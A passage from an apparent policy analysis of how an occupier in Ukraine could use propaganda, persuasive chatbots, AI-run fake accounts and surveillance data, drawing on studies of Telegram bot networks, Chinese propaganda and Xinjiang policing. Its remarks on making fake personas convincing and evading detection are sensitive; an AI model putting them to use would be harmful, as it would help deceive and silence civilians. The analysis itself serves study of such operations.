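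Messaging apps have been the main target since then. Russia has largely blocked Viber, Signal and Facebook Messenger, and in August 2025 it stopped calls on WhatsApp and Telegram. By mid-April 2026 the government had blocked Telegram almost completely for people in Russia, according to Domańska's *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026). Residents of the occupied territories had trouble using it from mid-March, according to The Insider, although the Russian minister for digital development had promised not to restrict it in the war zone. The block has been incomplete, and a woman in Crimea still described Telegram to Reporters Without Borders as her main source of information. In late July, Russia's security service put Telegram's founder on a wanted list. Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research organization, took this as preparation for a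 full block, according to InternetUA's *Кремль блокує Інтернет, щоб контролювати людей під час масової мобілізації* (2026).

Russia wants people to use Max instead, a messaging app from the technology company VK. Since September 2025, shops in Russia and the occupied territories have had to sell phones with Max installed, according to Reporters Without Borders' *In Ukraine's occupied territories, the Kremlin's messaging app Max*. The app accepts only Russian and Belarusian numbers, schools and public services use it, and state news outlets have channels on it. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia finds way to impose total control in occupied territories* (2026) cites a Ukrainian government centre as saying that heads of institutions in the occupied areas must get every employee onto the app. OHCHR's witnesses gave a milder account, saying that some civil servants had been instructed to install it.

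Children have the least choice about listening. Schools have given weekly lessons called "Conversations about Important Things" to pupils aged seven and over since 2022. In the autumn of 2025 the occupying authorities extended them to preschools, where some children are three years old. *Russian Occupation Update, September 10, 2026* (Bern, ISW, 2026) reports that Russia's education ministry is now making preschool classes in "traditional values" permanent. The Russian government announced that 85,000 children from four occupied regions went to summer camps in 2025, where the programme included patriotic lectures by soldiers.

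Controlling the ground adds to an occupier's control of the network, because the occupier can then decide which reporters see an event. A reporter told Moroziuk (2026) that Russian propagandists outnumbered Ukrainian journalists by 30 to 1 when civilians left the town of Oleshky in November 2026 (*Ukrainian journalists outnumbered 30 to 1 by Russian propagandists during Oleshky evacuation*). The Russian side tried to blame Ukraine for the humanitarian crisis there.

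War damage limits all of this, because even a compulsory chatbot can't reach a phone without a signal. Chiu (2026), in *Crimea's Dzhankoy Throttles Mobile Internet Amid Worsening Blackouts*, reports that in July the Russian-installed authorities in one Crimean town cut mobile service to eight daytime hours.

### Hearing without believing

Channels that residents are forced to use work well for delivering orders. In October 2025, Russia for the first time sent digital conscription notices to residents of the occupied territories through Gosuslugi, a government website for public services. Residents don't have to believe anything for such a notice to take effect, and the same is true of work schedules on Max or an announcement that the water will run for three hours on Thursday. An occupier that controls the only source of this information can get nearly everyone to read what it publishes,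 which helps with compliance, the easiest of the five outcomes.

It is much harder to judge what residents believe. Maryana, the woman in Crimea, told Reporters Without Borders that residents put Max on a separate phone whenever they can, and even some local officials reportedly hesitate to install it. Tetyana, from the Donetsk region, sends suspicious news to relatives elsewhere who can check it. A woman called Olena told the Kyiv Independent that she and her parents in occupied Zaporizhzhia discuss only everyday matters and then delete their messages.

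People who agree to speak to a foreign press-freedom organization are probably more sceptical of Russia than their neighbours, so their views may not be typical. Reuters' *Kremlin tightens web controls as Russians rely on VPNs and multiple phones* (2026) reports that plenty of Russians also use second phones, so having one is not a sign of loyalty to Ukraine. A survey would not settle the question, because nobody can poll these places freely. There is good evidence that Russia controls what people can receive and some evidence that many distrust Russia, but no sound measure of how many have come to believe it.

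The strongest argument that an occupier could persuade unwilling residents is that people who hear only one account of the war for years, and cannot look up another, may come to accept parts of it without ever trusting the source. This is more likely for events that residents cannot check themselves, such as who shelled a town 200 kilometres away, and more likely still for children too young to remember anything else. Russia seems to be planning for this. A decree of November 2025 calls for measures to strengthen "all-Russian civic identity" in the occupied regions and sets a target of involving 2.56 million residents in state initiatives, which measures participation but not belief.

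An occupier's control also makes it safer for residents to inform on each other, whether or not they believe the occupier's message. A woman told OHCHR that a Russian serviceman came to her flat to question her about watching a Ukrainian channel. She suspected that someone had heard it through the window and reported her. At a medical college in occupied Zaporizhzhia, staff searched students' phones, and students were encouraged to report classmates who spoke Ukrainian. This fits Kalyvas's account of places where one side is firmly in control, although the information here concerned television and language, not armed fighters.

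### If the chatbot were compulsory

A government that can require residents to use an app could also require them to go through a chatbot in it to get a permit or a pension. The hidden persuader in the American experiment failed because it could not get people to discuss the subject, and this requirement would solve that problem. The social media test suggests that the gain could be large, but its participants had volunteered, were paid and had no conflict with the researchers.

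The table below uses an invented town of 100,000 adults, of whom 80,000 oppose what the chatbot argues for. The first two rows repeat the earlier calculation. In the last two, 90 percent of adults are required to use the chatbot, so it reaches 72,000 opponents. The final row assumes that only one in five of them pays attention and that distrust of the army halves the effect on those who do.

| How people come to the chatbot | Opponents who pay attention | Share who change sides | People who change sides |
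|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent volunteer, all of them opponents | 5,000 | 21% | 1,050 |
| 5 percent volunteer, one in five an opponent | 1,000 | 21% | 210 |
| Compulsory, everyone attentive | 72,000 | 21% | 15,120 |
| Compulsory, few attentive, less trust | 14,400 | 10.5% | 1,512 |

The third row is the worrying case. A shift of 15,000 in a town of 100,000 would be enormous, and the table doesn't rule it out. But residents forced to use a chatbot would have to engage with it as openly as Americans who had signed up to use one. The fourth row looks more realistic, though its two discounts are guesses. It gives a shift of 1.5 points, somewhat more than the occupier would get from volunteers, but achieving it would take a good deal of coercion.

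Compulsion would probably also lower attention and trust. People who have to read a text to collect a pension skim it and learn which answers let them finish. The occupier could already withhold the pension from anyone who disobeyed, so part of any increase in obedience would come from that threat rather than the argument.

### Rival voices

Residents of occupied Ukraine have kept looking for other sources of information. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic around state filters, peaked in Kherson and Zaporizhzhia in July 2022, as the occupation authorities were trying to block VPNs in one region and social media in the other. In the Donetsk region, searches peaked in August 2024, after Russia had severely slowed YouTube. In both cases people noticed the loss and tried to regain access, although the searches don't show that they succeeded. A resident of occupied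 Luhansk whom Reporters Without Borders calls Ihor found a new VPN that "only works every other day".

Russia has responded by making it riskier to listen. Promoting a VPN can bring a fine of up to 80,000 roubles, and using one to reach material that the state calls extremist can bring a fine of 5,000. Soldiers search phones in the street and at checkpoints for anything Ukrainian, including banking apps, and OHCHR received reports of beatings and detentions afterwards. Residents may worry less about reading news from Kyiv than about being caught at a checkpoint with the app they used to read it.

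The filters have gaps even in Russia. Mediazona's *Russia’s internet censorship in 2026* (2026) reports that courts in Moscow and St Petersburg had begun convicting internet providers for letting traffic bypass the state's equipment. The same equipment filters traffic in the occupied territories, according to Ukraine's National Resistance Center, as cited in Ukrinform's *Russia restricts access to Western social media in occupied territories*. Russia is also moving from blocking listed services to allowing only listed ones. That would be much harder to get round, because a VPN that isn't on the list would fail to connect.

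Relatives may be the most effective outside voices. dekoder's *KakaoTalk, Krypto, VPN* (2026) describes Ukrainian families who have found online and offline loopholes to stay in touch across the front. Exiled journalists depend on similar contacts. The editor of RIA-Pivden, a Ukrainian outlet that covers the occupied south from the city of Zaporizhzhia, said that people under occupation can call her newsroom but it cannot call them. Residents therefore have to make contact first, so her audience is small but made up of people who want to hear from her.

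A rival's message also has an advantage when it concerns something the audience has seen. The Americans failed to counter Taliban messages about civilian casualties, in which the Taliban could cite the deaths of villagers whose families were listening. More fluent or more frequent American statements would not have removed that evidence.

Insurgents misjudge their audiences too. *Terrorist Propaganda* (Child, Gehring and colleagues, 2024) matched NATO's quarterly opinion surveys in Afghanistan from 2015 to 2018 with the release dates of 3,375 Islamic State videos, most of them filmed in Iraq and Syria. After a run of violent videos, Afghans thought worse of the Islamic State, the Taliban and the Afghan government. They also felt less safe travelling and were more likely to want foreign troops to stay.

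The group's violent videos, which were its most famous material, damaged its standing. Its videos about governing, which showed it handing out food or teaching the Koran, improved its standing, but by a smaller amount. They also improved the Taliban's standing, perhaps because the Taliban did similar things.

The Islamic State also ran a radio station in Nangarhar, in eastern Afghanistan, from late 2015. Its broadcasts called for war and attacked the Taliban, the government and foreign forces. Within about six months, people in range of the signal thought worse of the Taliban than people in nearby districts did, but their other opinions had hardly changed. By the time of the surveys in 2017 and early 2018, they also thought worse of the Islamic State and of the government's record on security. They trusted the foreign forces' messages less but were more likely to want those forces to stay.

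Child and colleagues could not observe who watched the videos, so they measured exposure by the number released since the previous survey. The later radio results are also puzzling because, by their own account, the tower had gone down for a second time by May 2017, before those surveys took place. Either the broadcasts had a lasting effect or something else in the same districts, such as the fighting, had changed people's minds.

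If the results are right, though, an occupier can benefit from people's fear of a worse alternative even if they don't believe or like the occupier. Afghans who distrusted what the foreign forces said still wanted their protection. A shared threat plays a similar part in the occupations that Edelstein counts as successful. An occupier could try to create this fear by exaggerating the enemy's cruelty, but that might also damage the local government's standing. In the Afghan results, violent messages also lowered people's opinion of the government that was supposed to keep them safe.

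### Which side gains from cheap AI

Both sides can run a persuasive chatbot, but the side with fewer resources could gain much more from it. Russia already has state television, local news sites, a messaging app and 30 propagandists for every Ukrainian journalist at an evacuation, so more text would add little. An exiled newsroom with a handful of staff could use the system to draft and translate text, and to answer readers at night.

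An audience that selects itself is also more useful to the resistance than to the occupier. If only willing people use the occupier's chatbot, it reaches people who already support the occupier and misses the reluctant majority. The resistance most needs the people who will take a risk to hear from it. Even if they are only 5 percent of a town of 100,000, an underground movement can do a great deal with 5,000 supporters. It may not have to change their minds, because it can tell them what to do and assure them that others are doing it.

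The resistance lacks access to its audience, and AI that writes messages does not provide it. Even a better article still has to get through the censorship filter, and its reader still has to get past the checkpoint. The occupier can also run fake VPNs and resistance chatbots to identify who uses them. Once residents suspect this, some will stop looking for resistance material, which helps the occupier even if its fakes never persuade anyone.

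Which side AI helps more probably depends on the network. Where people can reach foreign services without much danger, cheap AI should help the resistance more, because it has fewer writers and its audience is more willing to read what they produce. Where the occupier has blocked everything except its own apps, it has the advantage, but mostly because it controls routers and SIM cards and searches people at checkpoints. Occupied Ukraine in late 2026 is between these two cases and moving towards the second. If Russia completes its list of permitted services, Ukrainian outreach will depend heavily on relatives, satellite dishes and whatever people can carry across the front line, and better AI on either side would do little to change that.

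## Simulated support and public silence

Propaganda can keep people quiet even if none of them believes it. A resident who hates the occupation may say nothing because the neighbours seem content and it is dangerous to object alone. If most of the neighbours are silent for the same reason, the town looks loyal although most people in it are not. Inauthentic accounts are social media accounts that software or paid staff run while posing as ordinary people. An occupier could use them to make its opponents feel outnumbered without changing what anyone thinks of the occupation.

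### Hiding a private opinion

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, based a theory of revolution on preference falsification, which means publicly expressing an opinion you don't hold, usually out of fear. A government that most people hate can look secure because everyone is waiting for others to object first. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly larger can then cause the government to collapse quickly. The farmer in Hiep Hoa who went along with both the communists and the government was probably falsifying his preferences to at least one of them.

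In Kuran's model, each person publicly backs either the government or the opposition, and weighs two things. The first is reputation, because each side rewards its supporters, and the reward grows as more people join that side. The second is integrity, because it is unpleasant to say something one doesn't believe. People ignore their own effect on who governs, since one voice among thousands hardly matters. A person backs the opposition if

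F(S) + N(x) ≥ f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

where S is the share of people whom the person expects to back the opposition openly, and x is the person's private preference, from 0 for the government to 1 for the opposition. F and f are the rewards for siding with the opposition and the government, and N is the value of speaking honestly.

Suppose, for simplicity, that F, f and N all rise one for one with the quantity in brackets, apart from fixed amounts that cancel out. The condition becomes S ≥ 1 − x, so someone with a private preference of 0.8 speaks up once they expect at least 20 percent of others to do so. If the occupier adds a penalty c for open opposition, the condition becomes S ≥ 1 − x + c/2. With a penalty of 0.4, the same person speaks up only once they expect at least 40 percent of others to do so.

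An occupier can therefore keep people silent by raising c, which requires arrests, or by lowering S, which requires only misleading them about what others are doing.

### One hundred people in a square

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) analyzed how groups behave when their members watch each other and have different thresholds for joining in. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining start to exceed the drawbacks for that person.

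Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of people who must already be rioting before that person joins, and the thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, and the person with threshold 2 then sees two and joins. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

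If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody follows because everybody else needs to see at least two rioters. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Newspapers would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

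The general rule is

r(next) = G(r(now))

where r is the number of people taking part and G(r) is the number whose thresholds are r or lower. The crowd stops growing when G(r) equals r. In the first crowd, two people have thresholds of 1 or lower, so one rioter becomes two. In the second crowd only one person does, so the number stays at one.

An occupier could stop the first crowd without changing anyone's threshold by convincing the second person that nobody has started. An enemy of the occupier could restart the second crowd by inventing one extra rioter. *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran* (Schneier, 2025) describes an attempt to encourage people in this way. Citizen Lab, a research group, found more than 50 fake profiles on X urging Iranians to revolt, in an operation probably run by Israel. Some of their activity coincided with Israel's military campaign in June 2025. But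 people who turn out because of invented rioters may find themselves facing the danger alone.

Real crowds are probably less fragile than Granovetter's. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people sometimes act before they reach their threshold, or fail to act after it. The chance that someone takes part is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where T is the threshold, L is the percentage already taking part, and a larger m means that people follow their thresholds more strictly. With m at 0.2, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter joins with a probability of 45 percent. Someone with a threshold of 3 does so with a probability of 40 percent. With so many people close to joining, one of them will usually fill the gap. Macy and Evtushenko found that this small amount of randomness largely removed the fragility, and that it could even start a protest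 in a group with no natural instigator.

An occupier therefore can't rely on the absence of one protester to stop a protest, and would have to hide opposition on a large scale. But people probably follow their thresholds more strictly when soldiers may shoot at them, which would make protests somewhat more fragile. Nobody can observe thresholds directly, so it is hard to say which effect is larger.

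The model covers acts that depend on how many others join in, such as strikes, boycotts and demonstrations. It applies much less to hiding a fighter in a barn, which one household can do without knowing what the rest of the village thinks. It also covers decisions to cooperate with the occupier. Working as a clerk is safer when many others do it too, so exaggerating public support could attract recruits. But they would lack the protection of real numbers, and the resistance could find them just as easily.

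### Propaganda as a show of power

Crude propaganda may intimidate people even when it doesn't persuade them. *Twisted tongue* (2025), an article on Chinese propaganda, lists the political scientist Lisa Wedeen among the scholars who think its main purpose is intimidation. Huang's *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018) cites her work on Syria as evidence that citizens resist or ridicule official messages, but also that such messages still display the state's power. Many viewers mock China's main television news programme, but it airs across the country at seven every evening, and a state that can arrange this can presumably do other things too.

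Huang tested the idea in April 2016 on 598 Chinese internet users. One group read an extravagant poem in praise of Xi Jinping, another read a state editorial attacking a well-known critic, and a third read a report that 95 percent of overseas viewers had enjoyed a widely ridiculed television gala. A control group read none of these. All four groups then answered questions about the country and government and said how willing they were to join a "collective walk", a common code word for a protest.

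People who had read propaganda rated the country and its government about 4 points lower out of 100, averaged across five questions. They were also about 7 points less willing to protest. No subgroup became more favourable to the government, so persuasion does not explain why they were less willing to protest. Huang concludes that such propaganda can deter dissent in the short run but erodes the state's legitimacy, which becomes dangerous if the state's power later weakens.

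The drop could partly reflect caution, since people who have just been reminded of the state's power may be more careful about what they tell a stranger in an online survey.

A later experiment, from 2018, measured more directly what people believe about each other. Researchers showed state propaganda to some of 895 Chinese internet users. The propaganda raised viewers' own support for the government by about 4 points, but raised the support they expected from an average person by about 9. Viewers also expected other people to be less willing to protest. Their own willingness to protest did not change overall, which conflicts with Huang's result. The 2018 messages included a polished video, so they may have been less intimidating than Huang's. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that people overestimate how well propaganda works on others, and weaker evidence that this stops them from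 protesting.

An occupying army already displays its power with checkpoints and armoured vehicles, so one more poster probably adds little. Unlike a poster, which intimidates because everyone knows who put it up, fake comments from residents simulate support only if readers don't know who wrote them.

### Fake residents on Telegram

The most detailed evidence from an occupied territory comes from *Digital occupation*, published in July 2025 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the company OpenMinds. *Digital occupation* identified 3,634 automated accounts that had posted pro-Russian comments on Telegram channels for occupied parts of Ukraine. These accounts left 316,790 comments on the channels between January 2024 and April 2025.

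The researchers began with 2.9 million comments from 110 local channels and picked out accounts that posted unusually often or repeated identical comments. Other signs supported the identification. Usernames were often random strings of letters, and some accounts paired a woman's photograph with a man's name. When 124 accounts stopped on the same day in September 2024, 159 new ones became active within three days. Posting times did not help identify the accounts, because they were active at the same hours as real users.

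Only about a third of the 316,790 comments were unique. The accounts' operators seem to have used language models to rewrite one message in many ways. Some comments were grammatical but made no sense, and a few accidentally criticized Russia. The researchers infer the use of AI mainly from such mistakes, so they would be more likely to miss accounts whose comments were well written.

They sorted the comments into 69 themes. The largest by far was criticism of President Zelensky and the Ukrainian leadership, with 48,044 comments. Many other comments concerned daily life under occupation, including 10,576 about aid to residents and 9,591 about restoring the water supply. Positive messages about Russia were almost twice as common in these channels as in the other channels where the same accounts posted. According to DFRLab, the aim was to create the appearance of local consensus, not necessarily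 real agreement.

Most of the comments did not engage with other users, which avoided provoking a reply. One exception was an account that posted 1,391 comments in a single day, about one every 36 seconds, and adapted them to each conversation. Only 29 of those comments were in channels for the occupied territories.

The average channel received few comments a day from these accounts, although the totals are large. In the first 110 channels, the accounts wrote 96,684 of the 2.9 million comments, or about 3.3 percent. Across all the occupied-territory channels, they posted about 700 comments a day, probably fewer than three per channel. They could still dominate a particular discussion, as they did under one post about drone attacks, where they wrote five of the six comments.

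The difference matters if readers judge opinion by counting comments. Suppose 30 percent of the genuine comments in a channel criticize the occupier, all the fake comments praise it, and one reader will speak up only if at least 20 percent of the comments they see are critical.

| Share of comments that are fake | Criticism as a share of all comments | Does this reader speak up? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | Yes |
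| 3.3 percent, the average in the first 110 channels | 29% | Yes |
| Half | 15% | No |
| Five in six | 5% | No |

At the average rate that the researchers measured, the fakes would hardly change what this reader sees. The true rate was probably higher, because their method catches the clumsier accounts and misses paid staff who behave like ordinary users. But 30 percent is a high guess for the share of criticism in a place where a careless comment can lead to arrest. If fear has silenced nearly everyone, the fakes have little criticism to dilute and can only add praise, so that readers mistake the silence for contentment.

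DFRLab and OpenMinds did not measure how many residents read the comments, believed them or kept quiet because of them. DFRLab cites evidence from elsewhere that the prevailing view in a comment section encourages people who share it and discourages people who don't. Apparently no one has tested experimentally whether fake comments have this effect on people living under occupation. OpenMinds works with more than 30 governments and organizations, including Ukraine's government, and has a commercial interest in the threat. That is more of a reason for caution about the study's description of the propaganda as "insidious and unavoidable" than about its counts of public comments.

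### Fake residents on VKontakte

The same practice exists on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. The Moscow Times' *Online, Russia Invents Ukrainians Who Cheer On Its Occupation* used Botnadzor, a service that tracks Russia-linked fake accounts, to examine the occupation authorities' pages. It found scores of comments from fake residents on the Melitopol administration's page and thousands more on other official pages.

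One account belonged to "Roman Koshelev", supposedly 29, whose photograph came from a Telegram channel about sports nutrition. After power cuts in the Luhansk region, he wrote that walking around the house with candles was "even romantic". He also praised the felling of trees in Melitopol. Residents could see these problems for themselves, and the comment about candles is unlikely to have made anyone enjoy the blackout. But it could still have made a reader wonder whether other people minded as much.

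Unlike most of the Telegram accounts, some of these argued with real users and replied to each other. Two of them defended a Russian missile launch against a sceptic. Another user had a browser extension that labels suspected bots, and the fake accounts stopped posting after it labelled them. This suggests that a simple warning can disrupt such a conversation, at least when someone in it has such a tool.

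Vincent Berthier of Reporters Without Borders told The Moscow Times that bots exploit existing controversies rather than create them. He thinks bots work better in occupied Ukraine because independent reporters cannot work there, but that their effect is hard to separate from that of fake news sites and human-run accounts.

### Accounts that AI agents run

The accounts on Telegram mostly varied messages that somebody had already written. By 2026, some operators had handed the whole process to AI agents, which can operate software and finish tasks without constant instructions. According to The Jerusalem Post, The New York Times reported in September 2026 that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used freely available Chinese models this way. Hundreds of agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and used them to post false political information. American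 officials called it one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign.

The results seem to have been poor in the one case where an operator has described them. IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run accounts that posted both for and against Prime Minister Netanyahu. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said that it had bought 10,000 accounts but only about 1,000 worked, and that the comments they left to boost engagement were not very successful. IntelEye says this was defensive research and that it does not run influence campaigns, so it has a reason to play down its results, and Sellek's remark about the comments is only modest evidence of failure. The failure of about nine in ten accounts is more informative, because it shows that getting working accounts was also difficult.

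Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, found some form of generative AI in every influence network it described. One network from Israel had 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Its operators posed as local news outlets and activists in several countries, then used clusters of automated accounts to add relevant comments under their posts, a method they called "Mother-Child". About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, but that count may include other fake accounts and does not show that anyone changed their mind.

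Meta also describes fake polls, which simulate a majority more directly than fake comments do. ANO Dialog, an organization that the Moscow city government founded, worked with a Russian public relations firm to run opinion surveys with leading questions. In Moldova they used a fictitious research institute as a front, and the campaign advertised the survey results as trustworthy statistics. Moldovans could compare these results with independent polls, but residents of an occupied territory have none.

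Meta says its investigators can still find these networks by their behaviour and technical traces, even when AI writes the content. Meta has an interest in saying so, and its report can't include the networks it missed. Its methods would also be little help on a platform that the occupier controls. Telegram deleted some of the fake accounts posing as residents of occupied Ukraine, which forced their operators to keep making new ones. The managers of a Russian state app would have no reason to do the same. They could also delete genuine criticism, which would change the balance of comments without any bots.

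Agents have not yet taken over this work everywhere. *More sophistication, less slop*, a study by the contractor Two Six Technologies, found that the number of posts by Russian and Chinese fake accounts on X halved between 2024 and 2026. Each country kept between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts, and the operators were probably using AI to improve posts rather than to produce more of them. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, also suggest an effort to improve posts. They describe using personal profiles to make content for Taiwan and Hong Kong that "feels authentic" and avoids detection, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025).

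An occupier would probably find a few convincing fake accounts more useful than many crude ones. AI agents could give each fake resident a street, a job and a year of ordinary complaints before it mentioned politics. That would avoid the mistakes that exposed the accounts on Telegram. Small towns would be harder to fool, because people there expect a neighbour to have a cousin or an old classmate whom somebody knows.

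### When people see through it

The calculation from Sonin and Wright's model suggested that a fairly small share of fake neighbours can be enough to make people distrust everyone who appears to be a neighbour. Residents would then discount even praise from the minority who really welcome the occupier, which would make those supporters less useful as an example to others.

Fake comments still do some damage when residents disbelieve them. A resident who ignores every comment also ignores the genuine ones from people who object, and still doesn't know who would join a strike. How much this matters depends on what people already assumed about their neighbours. Citizens of a home-grown dictatorship may not know whether most others support the government, whereas many people under a foreign army will assume that their neighbours resent it, and can confirm this with relatives and close friends.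 Fake support that nobody believes would then do little to help the occupier.

Some residents might take the fakes as a show of power, because an occupier able to run thousands of accounts must have plenty of resources. This would follow from Huang's argument, but cheap AI weakens the inference. A daily broadcast to a whole country is impressive because few organizations could manage it, while ten thousand comments are much weaker evidence of resources once a small company can produce them.

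The occupier may also mislead itself. Kuran's main example is Iran, where a CIA study judged the Shah's position very secure in September 1977, 16 months before he fled. The Soviet Union kept supporting him until his last few weeks in power. In June 1978 the Shah himself still thought the demonstrators came from a fanatical fringe, although he had a brutal secret police to inform him. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted it would succeed.

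An occupier could exclude its own fake accounts before reading the comments. This is harder if several agencies and contractors run the accounts and each wants to report success. It also doesn't reveal what real residents think, because they write praise or nothing out of fear. As an occupier gets better at silencing complaints about the water supply, it learns less about where anger is growing.

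Kuran's cases do not show how often this ignorance harms a government, because he chose revolutions that took everyone by surprise and left out governments that misread their people and survived for decades. An occupier with a large garrison might also put down the kind of sudden uprising that toppled the Shah. But garrisons are expensive, and commanders move soldiers from places that seem calm to places that don't. If fake comments and frightened residents make a hostile town look calm, the occupier may withdraw the troops who were keeping it quiet.

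## Personal data, surveillance and individual threats

Even if an occupier can't tell what residents think from what they write online, it can collect records of what they do. Phone data shows where people go and whom they call, cameras show who enters a building, and pension records show who depends on a pension. Such data makes arguments only slightly more persuasive. In the British trials, giving a chatbot facts about the listener made it less than half a point more persuasive. The data is much more useful for threats and rewards, because the occupier can attach a consequence to what one named person does.

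### What makes a threat credible

A threat deters people only if disobeying is more likely to bring punishment than obeying is. Suppose a resident is thinking of carrying medicine to the fighters. The resident goes if

b > (h − f) × L

where b is the value the resident puts on helping, L is the harm that punishment would do, h is the chance of punishment for people who help, and f is the chance of punishment for people who don't.

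An army with poor records might punish 10 percent of the people who help (h) and, by mistake, 5 percent of those who don't (f). If the harm from punishment (L) is 100, helping adds only 5 to the harm a resident can expect. If better records raise h to 40 percent and f stays the same, helping adds 35. But if the army also uses its records to arrest anyone related to a suspect, f may rise to 30 percent. Helping then adds only 10, because many people who don't help are punished too.

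Likewise, a reward such as a travel permit gives people a reason to comply only if complying makes them more likely to get it. For both threats and rewards, the occupier needs records that tie conduct to a person, and officials who act on those records. A language model's ability to read millions of records might matter a great deal, but its fluency hardly matters because a threat or offer can be one sentence long.

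Residents also have to believe that the army knows what they did. Unlike a leaflet threatening anyone who helps the fighters, a summons gives residents evidence of this if it correctly states their name, their house and the evening they helped.

### Facial recognition and arrests in China

The best measurements come from China, where the government is policing its own citizens rather than an occupied population. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched police purchases of facial-recognition software with news reports of local unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest was followed by an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases the next quarter.

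This makes a simple comparison misleading, because the places with the most software are often those with the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used local weather, such as thunder, which helped to predict whether a prefecture would have unrest when it broke out elsewhere in China. They then checked whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition.

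One standard deviation more of the recognition software cut the effect of unrest-prone weather by about a quarter, and combining the software with high-resolution cameras cut it by at least half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, and AI bought by other government departments did not detectably reduce it either. This pattern fits the idea that identifying individuals is what deters people, because recognition software can name the people a camera films.

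Although the weather was close to random, the purchases were not, so well-equipped police forces may have differed in some other way. The simplest version of the estimate for the software alone is only marginally significant. Beraja and colleagues don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability. And protests happen in front of cameras, whereas most help for an armed resistance does not.

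Once a government can pick out its opponents, it may also treat everyone else worse. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, begins with Kuran's point that frightened people hide their opinions. Rulers who don't know which citizens are committed opponents provide services to everyone, hoping that satisfied moderates won't join a protest. If surveillance identifies the committed opponents, rulers can save money by arresting them and spending less on services for everyone else.

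Xu studied the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system that reached some Chinese counties before others. Police in counties that piloted its street cameras arrested about 0.1 more political activists per county each year than police in other counties. That nearly doubled arrests, but from a very low average of 0.13. It comes to about 66 extra arrests a year across the 660 pilot counties, although the figures rely on a US congressional commission's list of prisoners, which probably misses many.

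An earlier phase of the project, which built population databases and identity tracking, was associated with about 29 million yuan more security spending per county and 31 million yuan less welfare spending than would otherwise have been expected. Welfare spending still grew, but more slowly.

For an occupier, this result counts against the model by Berman and colleagues, in which an army provides services because it wants tips from residents. If machines supply the information, the army has less reason to provide services such as running water, and residents then have less reason to report what the machines can't detect.

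### The police platform in Xinjiang

The most detailed record of how authorities use personal data to punish people comes from Xinjiang, in north-western China. This too is domestic rule, although some of the region's Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people, want a separate state. A security company reverse-engineered a November 2017 version of a phone app for Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*. Officials used the app with a police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP).

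The IJOP collected data from checkpoints, cameras, petrol stations and electricity meters, and officials entered details such as people's blood types and car colours. If someone bought petrol for a car registered to another person, or used an unusual amount of electricity, the system alerted an official to find out why. The IJOP app listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. It also prompted officials to investigate people merely because a relative had a new phone number.

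Some flagged people could not leave China, some could not leave their home district, and others were sent to camps. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved around freely for a week after police released him from a detention centre. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and officers told him to keep away from public places. When he objected that he had been fine for a week, an officer explained that "they update the list every day".

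Alim could hardly have avoided this by behaving better, so under the earlier formula the threat should have been weak. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst who studies Chinese data collection, thinks the apparent randomness is deliberate, because people are more afraid when they don't know what will get them into trouble. Her view has some support, since many former residents said they avoided talking about anything of substance with relatives or neighbours. Vague rules can make people give up a wide range of harmless behaviour, at least while they still think caution improves their chances of staying out of trouble.

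The technology seems to have been fairly simple. Much of the IJOP appeared to run on if-then rules, though Human Rights Watch could not establish how far the central system used more advanced methods. People did much of the work. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch families, and the app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks.

In one week of June 2017, the platform produced 24,412 names of "suspicious persons", according to leaked documents published in 2019 by ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. Officials sent 15,683 of these people (about 64 percent) to camps and formally arrested 706 (about 3 percent). The Irish Times reports that they also put 2,096 under preventive surveillance and could not deal with another 5,508 for the time being.

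The camps also gave detainees points for "ideological transformation", study and discipline, according to a leaked manual. These points helped determine whether detainees could contact their families and when they could leave. Officials could observe obedience directly, but detainees who wanted to go home had a strong incentive to fake a change of mind.

China's embassy in London called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news". It described the camps as vocational centres for preventing terrorism and said Xinjiang had gone three years without a terrorist attack. China also rejected the assessment of human rights in the region by OHCHR (2022). Zhang (2022), in *UN's Xinjiang report 'coercive diplomacy'*, quotes a Chinese spokesperson who said the assessment presumed guilt and relied on a few separatists.

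Starting in 2013, Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in Chinese cities. Even if the attacks stopped, the platform may not be the reason. The authorities in Xinjiang were building camps, checkpoints and street-corner police stations in the same years, and locking up a large part of a population will probably reduce attacks even without an algorithm.

### Filtration and passports in occupied Ukraine

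Russia has used older methods for much the same purpose in the parts of Ukraine it occupies. One is filtration, the screening of civilians who want to leave or cross occupied territory. In September 2022, a senior UN human rights official told the Security Council that Russian forces were searching people, questioning them about their relatives and political views, taking their fingerprints and examining their phones. People who passed could travel on, but those the Russians linked to Ukraine's army or government risked detention. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, replied that this was ordinary registration, like that of Ukrainian refugees in the European Union.

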